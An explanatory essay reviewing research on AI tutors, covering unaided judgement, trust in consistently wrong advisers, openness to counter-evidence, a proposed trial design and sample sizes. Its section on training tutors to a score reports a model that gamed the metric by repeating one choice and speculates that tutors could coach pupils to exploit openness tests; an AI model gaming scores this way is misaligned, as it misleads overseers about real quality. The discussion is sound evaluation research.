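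The study therefore gives fairly good evidence that people did not become better at spotting fakes, but much weaker evidence that the AI made them worse. A comparison group could change either conclusion. The AI would have done no harm if people without it had also lost 15 points, and it would have helped if they had lost 25.

The test may also have missed something people learned. One participant said in the last session that the AI had taught them to check a story against several credible sources. That is a good habit, but it is little help on a test that shows only a picture and a headline.

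### What people and the AI said to each other

Rani and colleagues also looked for possible explanations for the results. They had a language model label each conversation for 21 tactics, such as asking guiding questions or giving the answer at the start, and then compared the tactics with people's accuracy on fake items.

When the AI asked more guiding questions, people tended to be slightly less accurate during the conversation (a correlation of −0.18, which could be chance) but more accurate on new items afterwards (0.29). When it asked people how confident they were, they tended to be less accurate afterwards (−0.42). When it gave the answer away at the start, people's judgements before the conversation tended to be less accurate (−0.31).

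These correlations are only a reason to run an experiment. Nobody assigned the tactics at random, and the AI may have asked more questions of people who were already doing well. If the researchers had tested all 21 tactics against three measures of accuracy, about three of the 63 correlations would have looked significant by chance.

People used expressions of agreement, such as "makes sense", in 20.9 per cent of cases in the first session and 28.5 per cent in the last. Phrases suggesting independent thinking, such as "I think" or "I doubt", stayed at around 7 per cent. The AI probed people's reasoning less often after the first session.

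Rani and colleagues removed every item that the AI misjudged, so people's growing agreement with it was sensible. They take that agreement as a possible sign of over-reliance, but a study of over-reliance needs an AI that is sometimes wrong.

### Tutors whose pupils managed alone

Other studies have found that pupils can do well on their own after working with an AI. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. Pupils worked through short units on the mathematics platform of Eedi, an education company, and received help if they got a unit's first question wrong. Some pupils always got a written hint. The rest chatted with a tutor, and for each session the platform randomly assigned either a human tutor or LearnLM, Google's model for teaching.

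The best measure of unaided judgement was the first question of the next unit, which covered a new topic. Pupils got it right 66.2 per cent of the time after a session with LearnLM, 60.7 per cent after a session with a human tutor and 56.2 per cent after a hint.

The advantage over hints is convincing. The 5.5-point advantage over human tutors is less certain, because its credible interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points. The researchers estimated a 93.6 per cent probability that LearnLM was better than the human tutors.

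A human tutor also checked every message that LearnLM drafted before the pupil saw it. Tutors approved about three quarters of the drafts with no changes or only tiny ones. When they stepped in, they most often changed the pace, because pupils grew frustrated with being questioned after they had understood. The 66.2 per cent therefore reflects an AI and a teacher working together. The next unit also came soon after the help, so the study tested effects over days at most, whereas Rani and colleagues followed people for a month.

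*Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) summarises an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with high-school mathematics students. Students who practised with an unrestricted chatbot, which simply answered their questions, learned less than those who practised with a textbook and notes. A version with guardrails, which gave hints instead of answers, removed this loss, but its users learned no more than the textbook group.

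Asher and colleagues tested whether a more active tutor could do better. They recruited 400 American adults who could not write an equation for a simple fencing problem, such as one about a rectangular field beside a river with 200 feet of fence. Everyone practised on three similar problems. After each attempt, one group saw only the correct answer, another also got a standard explanation, and a third got an additional explanation of their own mistake. The last group talked with a Socratic tutor, which asked smaller questions until they found the answer. If they were still stuck after six replies, it told them.

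Everyone then took a test without help:

| Feedback during practice | Harder versions of the practice problems | A field with one side missing | Several features combined | Minutes of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 41% | 66% | 46% | 6.8 |
| Standard explanation | 48% | 64% | 41% | 6.8 |
| Personal explanation | 42% | 60% | 36% | 7.3 |
| Socratic tutor | 54% | 66% | 42% | 13.3 |

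The Socratic group scored 9 points above the average of the two explanation groups on the harder versions of the practice problems, a barely significant difference (p = 0.048). On the other questions, the type of feedback made no detectable difference. Socratic practice took nearly twice as long, and the other groups might have caught up if they had spent the extra time on more problems. The test came straight after the session, so we don't know whether the advantage lasted.

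People in the Socratic group also felt better prepared for the test than those who got explanations, but they scored no better on two of the three kinds of question.

Asher and colleagues also describe a two-year trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor that 18 American middle schools built into daily mathematics lessons. The gains on standardised tests were small, and pupils used the tutor in only 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made mistakes. A tutor that helps only when pupils ask may have little effect, good or bad, on their unaided judgement.

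Most pupils will go on using AI after their lessons, so it also matters how they use it once nobody is guiding them. Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues studied this in a graduate robotics course in Switzerland (*Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?*, 2026). For six weeks, students programmed with either a Socratic tutor, which answered their questions with further questions, or a tutor that made them rewrite vague or lazy questions before it would answer. Afterwards, students could use an ordinary course chatbot for a three-week project.

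Students who had used the Socratic tutor were more likely to ask the ordinary chatbot for help with understanding, and students who asked for this kind of help tended to understand the project better. This is encouraging for openness, because someone who asks for reasons can re-examine them later.

The evidence on learning is weaker. The Socratic group learned no more than the other group in the first two lab sessions. In the third, the researchers estimate that it went from half a standard deviation behind to about a fifth of one ahead, but part of that gain could be an unusually low starting score returning to normal. The study also had no group without a tutor, and students chose whether to use the chatbot during the project.

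### An adviser that is always wrong

Someone with good unaided judgement should also notice when an AI is unreliable. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and gave their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer.

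In the first experiment, GPT-4.5 argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. After each conversation, the researchers told participants the correct answer. In the fifth conversation, the AI always disagreed with the participant. It persuaded 95 per cent of people if it had always been right, 80 per cent if it had been right half the time and 61 per cent if it had always been wrong.

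The second experiment was the same except that nobody told participants the correct answers. The AI then persuaded 90, 88 and 89 per cent, so its record made no difference.

People were unsure about the fifth question in the first two experiments. In the third experiment, the researchers chose the question each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, about 95 per cent on average, and the AI argued for the wrong answer. They also randomly assigned people to get feedback or not.

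| | AI had always been right | AI had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% persuaded | 21% persuaded |
| Without feedback | 38% persuaded | 48% persuaded |

The difference in the bottom row could easily be due to chance. So people learned to distrust a bad adviser only if someone else told them it had been wrong.

Even without feedback, people had some ability to tell when the AI was wrong. In the early conversations of the third experiment, the AI persuaded 81 per cent of those who disagreed with it when it argued for a true answer and 48 per cent when it argued for a false one. In the second experiment, people said the AI was wrong more often when it was always wrong than when it was always right, but in the last conversation they followed the advice of both AIs equally often. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to keep their own answer but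 not confident enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

It is harder to say whether the 61 per cent in the first experiment were too trusting, because that depends on their earlier experience of chatbots. On average, they were about 60 per cent sure of their own answer before the last conversation. Someone with no prior opinion of the adviser, who had seen it fail four times out of four, should expect it to be right about one time in six. Its disagreement should then have made her 88 per cent sure of her own answer. But if she took it for an ordinary chatbot, and had found such chatbots right in 18 of 20 earlier cases, she would still expect it to be right three times in four after the four failures. Its disagreement should then have lowered her confidence in her own answer to 33 per cent, and she should have switched.

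Jones and colleagues also looked at who resisted the AI. Need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys thinking hard, made a small difference. For each standard deviation increase, the AI persuaded about 4 percentage points fewer people. People who said they knew a lot about physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly at the start, but the AI persuaded them just as often as others.

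This resistance does not show that people are open to revising their beliefs, because the analysis combined true and false arguments. A person who enjoys thinking might resist the AI because she recognizes its bad arguments, or because she is good at finding reasons to keep her own answer.

The fourth experiment came closest to comparing two sources. Participants discussed the questions with either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone got feedback. The AI won people over or kept them on its side in 83 per cent of conversations, compared with 65 per cent for the human advisers. A good record raised the AI's success in the last conversation from 55 to 90 per cent but made no detectable difference for the human advisers.

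This is not the same-correction test, because the AI and the human advisers made different arguments. The AI's messages were about four times as long, and the human advisers often backed a correct answer with a bad explanation. Participants did not know whether their adviser was a human or an AI. About half of those talking to a human thought it was an AI, and they were persuaded about as often (51 per cent) as those who guessed correctly (47 per cent). The arguments may therefore have mattered more than whether people thought an AI was making them, but people's guesses may have depended on how good the arguments were.

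All of this happened in a single session of short conversations about questions few people care about, with no reward for accuracy. Outside the laboratory, feedback is often slow, and on contested questions it may never come.

### Able to judge, unwilling to reconsider

A pupil can judge very well without the AI and still refuse to reconsider what she learned from it. Suppose an AI tutor teaches two gardeners to diagnose plant diseases from photographs of leaves, and also teaches them that copper spray does no harm to the soil. Without the tutor, Anna diagnoses 18 of 20 new leaves correctly and Ben diagnoses 10. A tester then gives them both a sound study that found far fewer earthworms in sprayed soil. Anna won't read it because she thinks people who complain about copper know nothing about gardening. Ben reads it and becomes much less sure that the spray is harmless.

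On the measures that Rani, Asher and the LearnLM Team used, Anna's lessons succeeded and Ben's failed, even though Anna has a closed belief about copper and Ben doesn't. So the decline that Rani and colleagues found is no evidence that anyone's mind had closed. Their participants may have become worse at spotting fakes while remaining willing to hear that they had got one wrong.

People can do well on new problems without being open to revising what they learned, because such tests usually require them to apply it, not question it. Suppose an AI tutor taught that yellow leaves mean a lack of iron, and this is true of 18 of the 20 leaves in the test. A gardener who applies the rule without looking any further gets 90 per cent. To find out whether he can question the rule, the tester needs to include more exceptions, with visible signs that something else is wrong. She could then show him the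 laboratory results and see whether he changes the rule or decides that the laboratory made a mistake.

Unaided judgement is still worth measuring alongside openness because it helps explain why someone ignores counter-evidence. If Ben ignores a study because he can't follow it, he needs more teaching. Anna's score makes that explanation less likely for her, but diagnosing leaves and reading a soil study are different skills, so the tester would have to check that she can do both.

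## Could a trial tell a tutor that keeps minds open from one that closes them?

Anna's tutor taught her to diagnose leaves very well but left her unwilling to read a study about copper. To find out whether that way of teaching closes minds, researchers would have to compare her tutor with one whose pupils diagnose leaves just as well. Comparing Anna with Ben wouldn't help much. He may have read the study calmly only because he had learned too little to have a view worth defending.

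The tutors worth comparing are those whose pupils would do equally well on an ordinary exam. Pupils of an autonomy-preserving tutor can still revise what they learned for good reasons, whereas pupils of a closing tutor no longer do so. A trial would have to show that both groups know about the same amount, then test whether they respond differently to good counter-evidence.

Showing that two groups learned the same amount takes a special test, since a small trial can easily miss a real difference. Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) used one in *StudentBench*, with 2,383 students in a paid study of tutoring for the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools. Participants spent an hour with an AI tutor or a human tutor, or watched unrelated videos, and then took a test without help. The researchers treated a gap of up to 4.09 percentage points, a quarter of a standard deviation,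 as too small to matter. People with AI tutors gained 0.58 points less than people with human tutors, with a margin of error from 2.18 points less to 1.03 points more. That whole range fell inside the limit, so the researchers could call the two kinds of tutoring equivalent for the exam as a whole, though not for its verbal half alone.

### Four tutors and five measures

A trial might also include tutors that teach nothing and tutors whose pupils believe whatever they heard last. The table shows the expected results for each kind of tutor after a lesson on one well-supported claim.

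| Tutor | Belief left after a month | Response to counter-evidence | AOT questionnaire | Calibration after the lesson | Unaided judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy-preserving | Most of it | Large if strong, small if weak | No change | Good | Good |
| Closing | Most of it | Small either way | No change | Good | Good |
| Ineffective | Little or none | Large if strong, small if weak | No change | Good | Poor |
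| Leaves pupils pliable | Most, unless someone objects | Large either way | No change, or higher | Good | Good |
| **Tutors with the same result** | All but the ineffective one | Autonomy-preserving and ineffective | All four | All four | All but the ineffective one |

Some of these entries may look odd. Pupils who learned nothing can be well calibrated if they say "50 per cent" and are right half the time. Questionnaire scores should stay the same after a single lesson unless the tutor has coached pupils in the answers. A persuasive tutor could well make its pupils overconfident, but a tutor can close minds without doing so, as the class that ignored its test strips showed.

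Pupils' response to counter-evidence comes closest to separating the four tutors, provided that some pupils get strong evidence and others get weak. Suppose strong evidence moves the autonomy-preserving tutor's pupils by 1.2 in log-odds and weak evidence moves them by 0.1. Their selectivity, the difference between the two, is 1.1. The closing tutor's pupils move by 0.1 and 0, and the pliable pupils by 1.2 and 1.1, so both groups have a selectivity of only 0.1. Selectivity therefore separates the autonomy-preserving tutor from the two harmful ones, and the size of the movements separates those two from each other. The ineffective tutor's pupils are also selective, because they can weigh evidence about a question on which they have no opinion, but they fail the test of unaided judgement. The two movements and a good test of learning are therefore enough to separate all four tutors.

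### A trial on an invented island

No published trial appears to combine these measures. The closest is *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), in which about 375 people rated their belief in misconceptions about psychology. Some then talked to an AI designed to correct the misconception they held most strongly, while others talked to a neutral AI or read a textbook. Belief afterwards averaged 51 out of 100 for the correcting AI and 86 for the neutral one. The experiment measured how far the lesson moved people. A trial of openness should also compare tutors with each other and with a text, but it would then have to give people reasons against what they had learned.

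Suppose researchers invent an island where a disease called blue rust is killing the trees, and pupils have to judge whether beetles or rain spread it. Nobody has heard of the island, so pupils start out equal, and the researchers can decide how strong each piece of evidence is. The lesson contains two clues: trees near beetle nests fall ill first, and new cases appear in the weeks when beetles fly. Each clue is three times as likely if beetles spread the rust as if rain does. A pupil who starts at even odds should end at 9 to 1, or 90 per cent sure that beetles spread the rust.

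The trial could then run as follows.

1. Researchers randomly assign pupils to one of four lessons with the same clues. A persuading tutor argues for beetles and adds that only people who don't know the island still blame the rain. A reasoning tutor gives the clues, the best objections, and the kind of evidence that would change its conclusion. A questioning tutor hands over the clues and asks pupils what they make of them. The remaining pupils read a plain text.
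2. Straight after the lesson, pupils predict which new trees will fall ill, without the tutor, and say how likely they think it is that beetles spread the rust.
3. A month later, they make more predictions and give their credence again.
4. Researchers randomly assign everyone who has come back to strong or weak counter-evidence. The strong report describes a tree that caught the rust under a net that kept beetles out. This happens in 80 per cent of tests if rain spreads the rust and 20 per cent if beetles do. The weak report is the same except that the net was torn, so the tree would have fallen ill equally often either way.
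5. Half the pupils who get each report receive it from the AI that taught them, or from an unfamiliar chatbot if they read the text. The other half receive it from a forester who had nothing to do with the lesson.
6. Pupils say what they think the report shows and give their credence once more. They fill in the open-mindedness questionnaire last, so that its items don't prompt them to act open-minded.

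The researchers would swap beetles and rain throughout for half the pupils, with roofs in place of nets, in case people find insects more plausible culprits than rain. Northcutt and colleagues did something similar with their two exam papers, so that a difference in difficulty would not be mistaken for learning.

A pupil who learned the lesson and forgot nothing should go from 90 to 69 per cent confident after the report on the sound net and stay at 90 after the report on the torn one. The main outcome is selectivity, the difference between the average changes in log-odds after the two reports. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as forgetting or a wish to please the researchers, cancels out. The reports differ by only a few words, so a pupil can't do well by reacting to their length or tone.

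The second random assignment also helps with dropouts. If sceptical pupils are more likely to leave the persuading tutor's class, those who return are no longer typical. But the researchers still divide them at random between the two reports, so the comparison between strong and weak evidence within that class remains fair. Dropouts could still bias comparisons with other classes, so the researchers would have to report how many pupils returned from each class.

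The trial includes the text as a comparison for the tutors, though *Althea* (2026), a study of an AI fact-checking assistant, points out that no condition is truly neutral, since asking people to evaluate a claim already makes them think about it. The persuading tutor is there to check whether the trial can detect minds closing. The researchers have written a remark into its lesson that should close minds if anything in a short lesson can. If its pupils are as selective as those who read the text, then either such remarks do little damage in one lesson or the trial is not sensitive enough to detect it, and good results for the other tutors would be weaker evidence that they keep minds open.

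Sending the report from two sources shows whether pupils will revise a belief for anyone except the AI. Some evidence suggests they will. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments with 2,594 people and found that their debunking AI still lowered conspiracy beliefs by 10.7 points among people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation below average. These people were probably responding to the arguments, so similar arguments from a forester should also move them.

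### How many pupils it would take

The number of pupils depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. Suppose they accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between two groups. They need:

pupils per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the difference measured in standard deviations. For d = 0.2, the formula gives 392, or about 400 pupils per group. That is enough to compare how much pupils learned from two lessons. It is also enough to show that they learned equally well under Northcutt and colleagues' rule, which sets a limit of 0.25 standard deviations, because the margin of error would be about 0.12 either way.

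Comparing two tutors on selectivity takes more pupils because selectivity is already a difference between two groups. The comparison is a difference between differences, so it contains the random variation of four groups instead of two. The 2 in the formula becomes a 4, which gives 784, or about 800 pupils per group. Two tutors would need 3,200 pupils and all four lessons 6,400. If seven in ten come back after a month, about the share who returned in Hackenburg and colleagues' longest study, the researchers would have to start with about 9,100 pupils to end with 6,400.

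A difference of 0.2 standard deviations is small. If pupils' changes in log-odds have a standard deviation of 1, and both classes ignore the torn net, one class would fall from 90 to 75 per cent after the strong report and the other from 90 to 79. Researchers who cared only about effects twice as large would need a quarter as many pupils.

Testing whether the source of the report matters would require even more pupils. With 400 pupils hearing from the AI and 400 from the forester in each cell, the trial could detect an effect of source on the gap in selectivity between two tutors only if that effect were about 0.4 standard deviations or larger. Detecting an effect of 0.2 would take 1,600 pupils in each of eight cells, or 12,800 for two tutors. It would be sensible to choose one main comparison in advance, probably the persuading tutor against the reasoning tutor, and treat the rest as exploratory.

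The trial would need fewer pupils if each one saw both kinds of evidence, on two separate claims and in random order. If pupils' two responses have a correlation of 0.5, about 400 pupils per tutor are enough, instead of 1,600. But a pupil who has just read about a torn net may start looking for a problem in every report. The researchers could check for this by separately analysing the first report each pupil saw.

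### The case for a tutor that asks questions

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, argues for an AI that questions people instead of steering them. He expects people to need AI to cope with a growing number of decisions, and worries that an AI that frames those decisions will gradually replace their priorities with someone else's. He compares this to nudging, which influences choices through how they are presented, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension unless they opt out. He argues that a nudge may suit the world as it is now but can leave people less able to adapt when the world changes.

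Koralus takes a good philosophy tutor as his model. Suppose a student thinks that knowledge is justified true belief, and that looking at her watch justifies her belief about the time. The tutor asks whether she would know it was noon if she looked at her watch at noon and it showed the right time, but the watch was broken. Most people say she wouldn't, and then have to reconsider what knowledge is. Koralus argues that the student has changed her view by her own judgment, so the new view is hers no matter who asked the question. She may never find out what the tutor thinks, and she may end up disagreeing with him.

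Koralus thinks questions can do harm. He describes a hurried customer who would normally order fish and vegetables from a delivery service. The customer sees a sign about what is most popular in his area, worries that he is missing out, and orders something he wouldn't have chosen on reflection. The sign took no option away and told him nothing false. For Koralus, an outside question preserves autonomy only if it helps the person towards what he calls *erotetic equilibrium*, a state in which her judgement would survive the questions she ought to consider. He concludes that the AI must itself be trying to find the truth.

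Koralus's argument is conceptual, and he doesn't test it on anyone. But it suggests that pupils of the questioning tutor on the island should respond equally well to the net report whether it comes from the AI or the forester, because they never heard the tutor endorse a conclusion. The researchers could also test his warning about misleading questions by adding a tutor that asks only about the beetles' nests and flying season, never about the rain. If its pupils proved less selective than those of the even-handed questioner, the choice of questions would matter more than whether the tutor teaches by asking them.

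A tester who only asks questions will also find it hard to tell equilibrium from closure. A pupil who has thought about every objection in the lesson will keep her view when the tester raises them again, and so will a pupil who has stopped listening. The report about the sound net is new to both, and only the pupil who is still listening should change her credence.

### Pupils who end up equally sure

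The questioning tutor will probably leave some pupils undecided, while the persuading tutor may convince nearly all of its class. Comparing only the pupils in each class who left the lesson 90 per cent sure would undo the random assignment, because the two tutors may have convinced different kinds of pupils.

Suppose each class has 50 trusting pupils and 50 cautious ones. When pupils who are 90 per cent sure of something meet good counter-evidence, the trusting ones' confidence falls by 10 points and the cautious ones' by 20, whichever tutor they had. The persuading tutor brings all 100 pupils to 90 per cent, so their average fall is 15 points. The questioning tutor brings only the trusting pupils to 90 per cent, so those pupils' average fall is 10 points. The questioning tutor appears to have made its pupils more stubborn, although neither tutor has changed how anyone responds to evidence.

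The same problem arises in studies of learning. *CauProphet* (2026), a paper on teaching AI agents to reason about causes, works through the data from Bastani and colleagues' mathematics experiment. During practice, students whose AI gave answers scored 13.7 points more than students without AI, and those whose AI gave hints scored 36.1 points more. The paper's agent estimated the effect on the later exam without adjusting for practice scores, because the AI tutoring had already changed them. Comparing students with equal practice scores would have matched ordinary students who had AI with unusually strong students who did not.

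Excluding participants after random assignment can cause the same problem. Northcutt and colleagues left out 186 sessions in which students had taken too little part in the AI tutoring, and the share left out ranged from 3 to 15 per cent across tutors. When they put nearly all of these sessions back as a check, the gap between AI and human tutors changed only from 0.58 to 0.43 points, so the exclusions did little harm in that case.

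The best approach is to keep every pupil in the comparison and make the lessons equally convincing before the trial. Researchers can test the tutors on small groups and adjust them until the average pupil leaves each lesson about equally sure, then fix the lessons and recruit new pupils for the real trial. They could also let pupils continue a lesson until they get eight out of ten predictions right, and still count those who never do. Measuring changes in log-odds would not be enough by itself, since Kovach and colleagues found that people's responsiveness varies with how confident they are at the start.

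### Beliefs that pupils care about

Callan and Arena trace closed-mindedness to emotional attachment, but few pupils will become attached to a theory about imaginary beetles, and their friendships won't depend on what they believe about blue rust. A trial on the island could detect closed-mindedness that comes from deferring to the AI or from learning to dismiss critics, but it would probably miss the kind that comes from identity.

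Researchers could raise the stakes a little by asking pupils to sign a public letter recommending that the islanders burn the beetles' nests. Backing down would then be embarrassing, though still much easier than giving up a religion. A better option is to repeat the trial on a real question with honest evidence on both sides, such as whether homework helps young children, and have experts sort the studies into strong and weak. Pupils would arrive with different opinions and knowledge, but random assignment would balance these on average. If a tutor's pupils were selective about the rust but not about homework, researchers would know that attachment was a likely cause and that pupils' ability to judge evidence was an unlikely one.

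If pupils think the invented island is real, the researchers are planting false beliefs, which is an ethical problem of its own. The researchers can avoid this by saying at the start that the island is imaginary and that they have already decided what spreads the rust. Pupils can still hold real beliefs about what the researchers decided, as the players did in Batista and Griffiths' number game, and a bonus for accurate answers gives them a reason to care. Some researchers may prefer to let pupils think the island exists, so that the belief feels like ordinary knowledge.

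In that case the researchers must debrief everyone, and must wait until the last session to do so. The debriefing in *Althea* did not reveal which claims were true, so it could not influence the answers people gave about ten days later. A brief retraction often fails to remove a belief completely, but a trace of belief in blue rust would do little harm. The persuading tutor's remark that only ignorant people disagree is more serious, since pupils might apply it to critics in general. The debriefing should therefore explain how the tutor persuaded them, as the fuller debriefing in Ross and colleagues' experiments did with first impressions. The researchers could then give these pupils a report about another invented disease, to check that they judge it as well as the other pupils do.

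### One lesson and years of use

A trial of a half-hour lesson can't show what happens to a child who asks the same tutor about everything from the age of eight. A tutor might do no measurable harm in one session but a good deal of harm over a thousand. Pupils might also learn to check a tutor after seeing it make mistakes for a year.

Longer trials are feasible. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-month high school trial in which an AI tutor that adapted the order of practice problems improved results on a final exam taken without help. To measure openness, schools could use different tutors for a year, and researchers could give every pupil the island test at the start and a test about another invented place at the end.

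Schools would probably have to assign whole classes to a tutor, and pupils in the same class resemble each other, so each extra pupil adds less information. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (class size − 1) × the correlation between classmates. With classes of 25 and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 2.2, so each tutor would need 880 pupils, or about 35 classes, instead of 400 pupils. The selectivity comparison would need a smaller increase, because researchers could still give strong and weak reports to different pupils in the same class.

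The choice of outcome measure also needs care, since general tests may miss changes over a school year. *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026) reports a pilot in which students used a Socratic AI during a one-semester course on research methods. They improved in the subject but not on a standardised test of critical thinking. Their AI literacy also improved in most areas, except reasoning about how AI systems may influence people's beliefs. Many had used the AI to confirm what they already thought. *Fluency Without Evidence* (2026), on AI in graduate courses, measures open-mindedness with five self-rated items, which would be a weak basis for judging a year of tutoring.

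### When developers train on the score

If schools began to choose tutors by their pupils' openness scores, developers would train tutors to raise those scores. *The learner who does not learn* (Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz, 2026) describes training a model to raise a different score, which measures how well a tutor adapts to its pupil. The tutor received a short description of a learner and planned five activities, making five choices for each, such as how much support to give. The researchers rated how well each of the 25 choices suited the learner's situation, on a scale from −1 to +1, and took the average. After scoring a leading model's plans for 2,000 imaginary learners, they trained an open model to do better on the weakest cases.

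The average score for those cases rose from 0.05 to 0.42. But 31 trained educators, rating the plans without knowing which were which, gave the new ones an average of 3.03 and the old ones 4.46. The score did not account for changes in the learner, so a plan got the highest average by repeating the best choice five times, which the trained model did in every case. A beginner would get as much guidance in the last activity as in the first, although guidance should decrease as the learner improves. When the researchers changed the score to account for the learner's progress, the apparent improvement shrank but did not disappear.

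A tutor could game each measure of openness. One trained to make pupils respond more to strong counter-evidence might produce pupils like Lena, who respond just as much to a passer-by. One trained on questionnaire scores could teach pupils the right answers. Selectivity is harder to game because pupils have to change their belief for one report and keep it for another, but a tutor could still coach them to look for the word "torn", which would give them perfect scores on the island without helping them anywhere else.

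Adak and colleagues describe a related trade-off in training tutors. Scores for each reply are easy to train on but also easy to exploit, while pupils' later results are closer to real learning but slow and noisy. For openness, the best protection against exploitation is probably for someone other than the developer to invent a new place and a new flaw for every trial, and to keep the material secret until the trial ends. Northcutt and colleagues similarly never showed their exam to the AI tutors. Schools should also look at selectivity and learning together, since a tutor that taught nothing would still score well on selectivity.

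### Grading what the tutor writes

A trial with thousands of pupils is too expensive to repeat every time a company updates its model, so developers will want a cheaper substitute. Most substitutes grade the tutor's words. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) lists 48 ways an AI tutor can harm learning, in 11 groups. Several resemble what a tutor that closes minds might do, such as making one-sided claims, suggesting a false consensus, failing to challenge the learner's reasoning, and encouraging too much trust in AI.

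The researchers tested 11 models on 3,135 single questions and 2,820 longer conversations about mathematics, physics and chemistry. Three other language models decided by majority vote whether each reply was harmful. Harm involving excessive trust, loss of agency or emotional attachment rose from 17.7 per cent of single replies to 77.8 per cent of longer conversations. But the researchers had written the student's side of those conversations to push the tutor towards harm, so the figures don't show how often it happens in ordinary lessons. Most of the models were also small or old by 2026 standards.

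Some of these grades have little to do with openness. In one example, a student solving 3x + 5 = 20 asks whether x is 2. A tutor that replies "No, x = 5" and shows the working is graded unsafe, because the student no longer has to reason. That may well be bad teaching, but the student can still check the answer by putting 5 into the equation, and the reply doesn't discourage her from doing so. A tutor that withheld answers and asked good questions would do better on this point, even if it also told her that only fools doubt the method, which might close her mind.

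Nobody seems to have checked whether such grades predict effects on learners' openness. Two doctoral students with teaching experience labelled a sample of the replies in SafeTutors, and the researchers report substantial agreement (a kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect). The researchers used a language model to judge whether students would learn more over a conversation. Checks on other benchmarks are similar. *MMTutorBench* (2025), which covers mathematics problems with images, reports a correlation of 0.725 between a language model's marks and those of human experts. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) comes a little closer to measuring effects on learners by scoring separately whether students take up the chatbot's guidance or bypass it, but it also uses a language model to score the transcripts.

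Adak and colleagues found the same gap across 88 studies of AI tutors. Of these, 76 offered evidence about the quality of teaching or something stronger, 10 measured how much people learned, and one tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. They warn that these are not failure rates, because many of the studies had other aims. None of the five levels in their scale for ranking evidence concerns whether learners can still revise what they were taught.

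Ratings of a tutor's teaching can be a poor guide even to how much students learn, which is easier to measure than openness. Northcutt and colleagues had 51 expert tutors compare the AI tutors' lesson plans and practice problems, and also counted good teaching habits in the conversations. Some models that did poorly on these measures still produced learning gains as large as human tutors did. The researchers suspect that quick replies, which were associated with more messages and more practice, helped make up for weaker teaching.

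Researchers could trust a substitute more if they ran the island trial with a dozen tutors and compared each tutor's grade with its pupils' selectivity. With only 12 tutors, the correlation would have to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so a moderately useful grade might fail the test by chance. The cheaper design, with 400 pupils per tutor, would require about 4,800 pupils. The result would apply only to tutors whose developers had not trained them on the grade, so researchers would need to repeat the check once companies began to advertise their scores.
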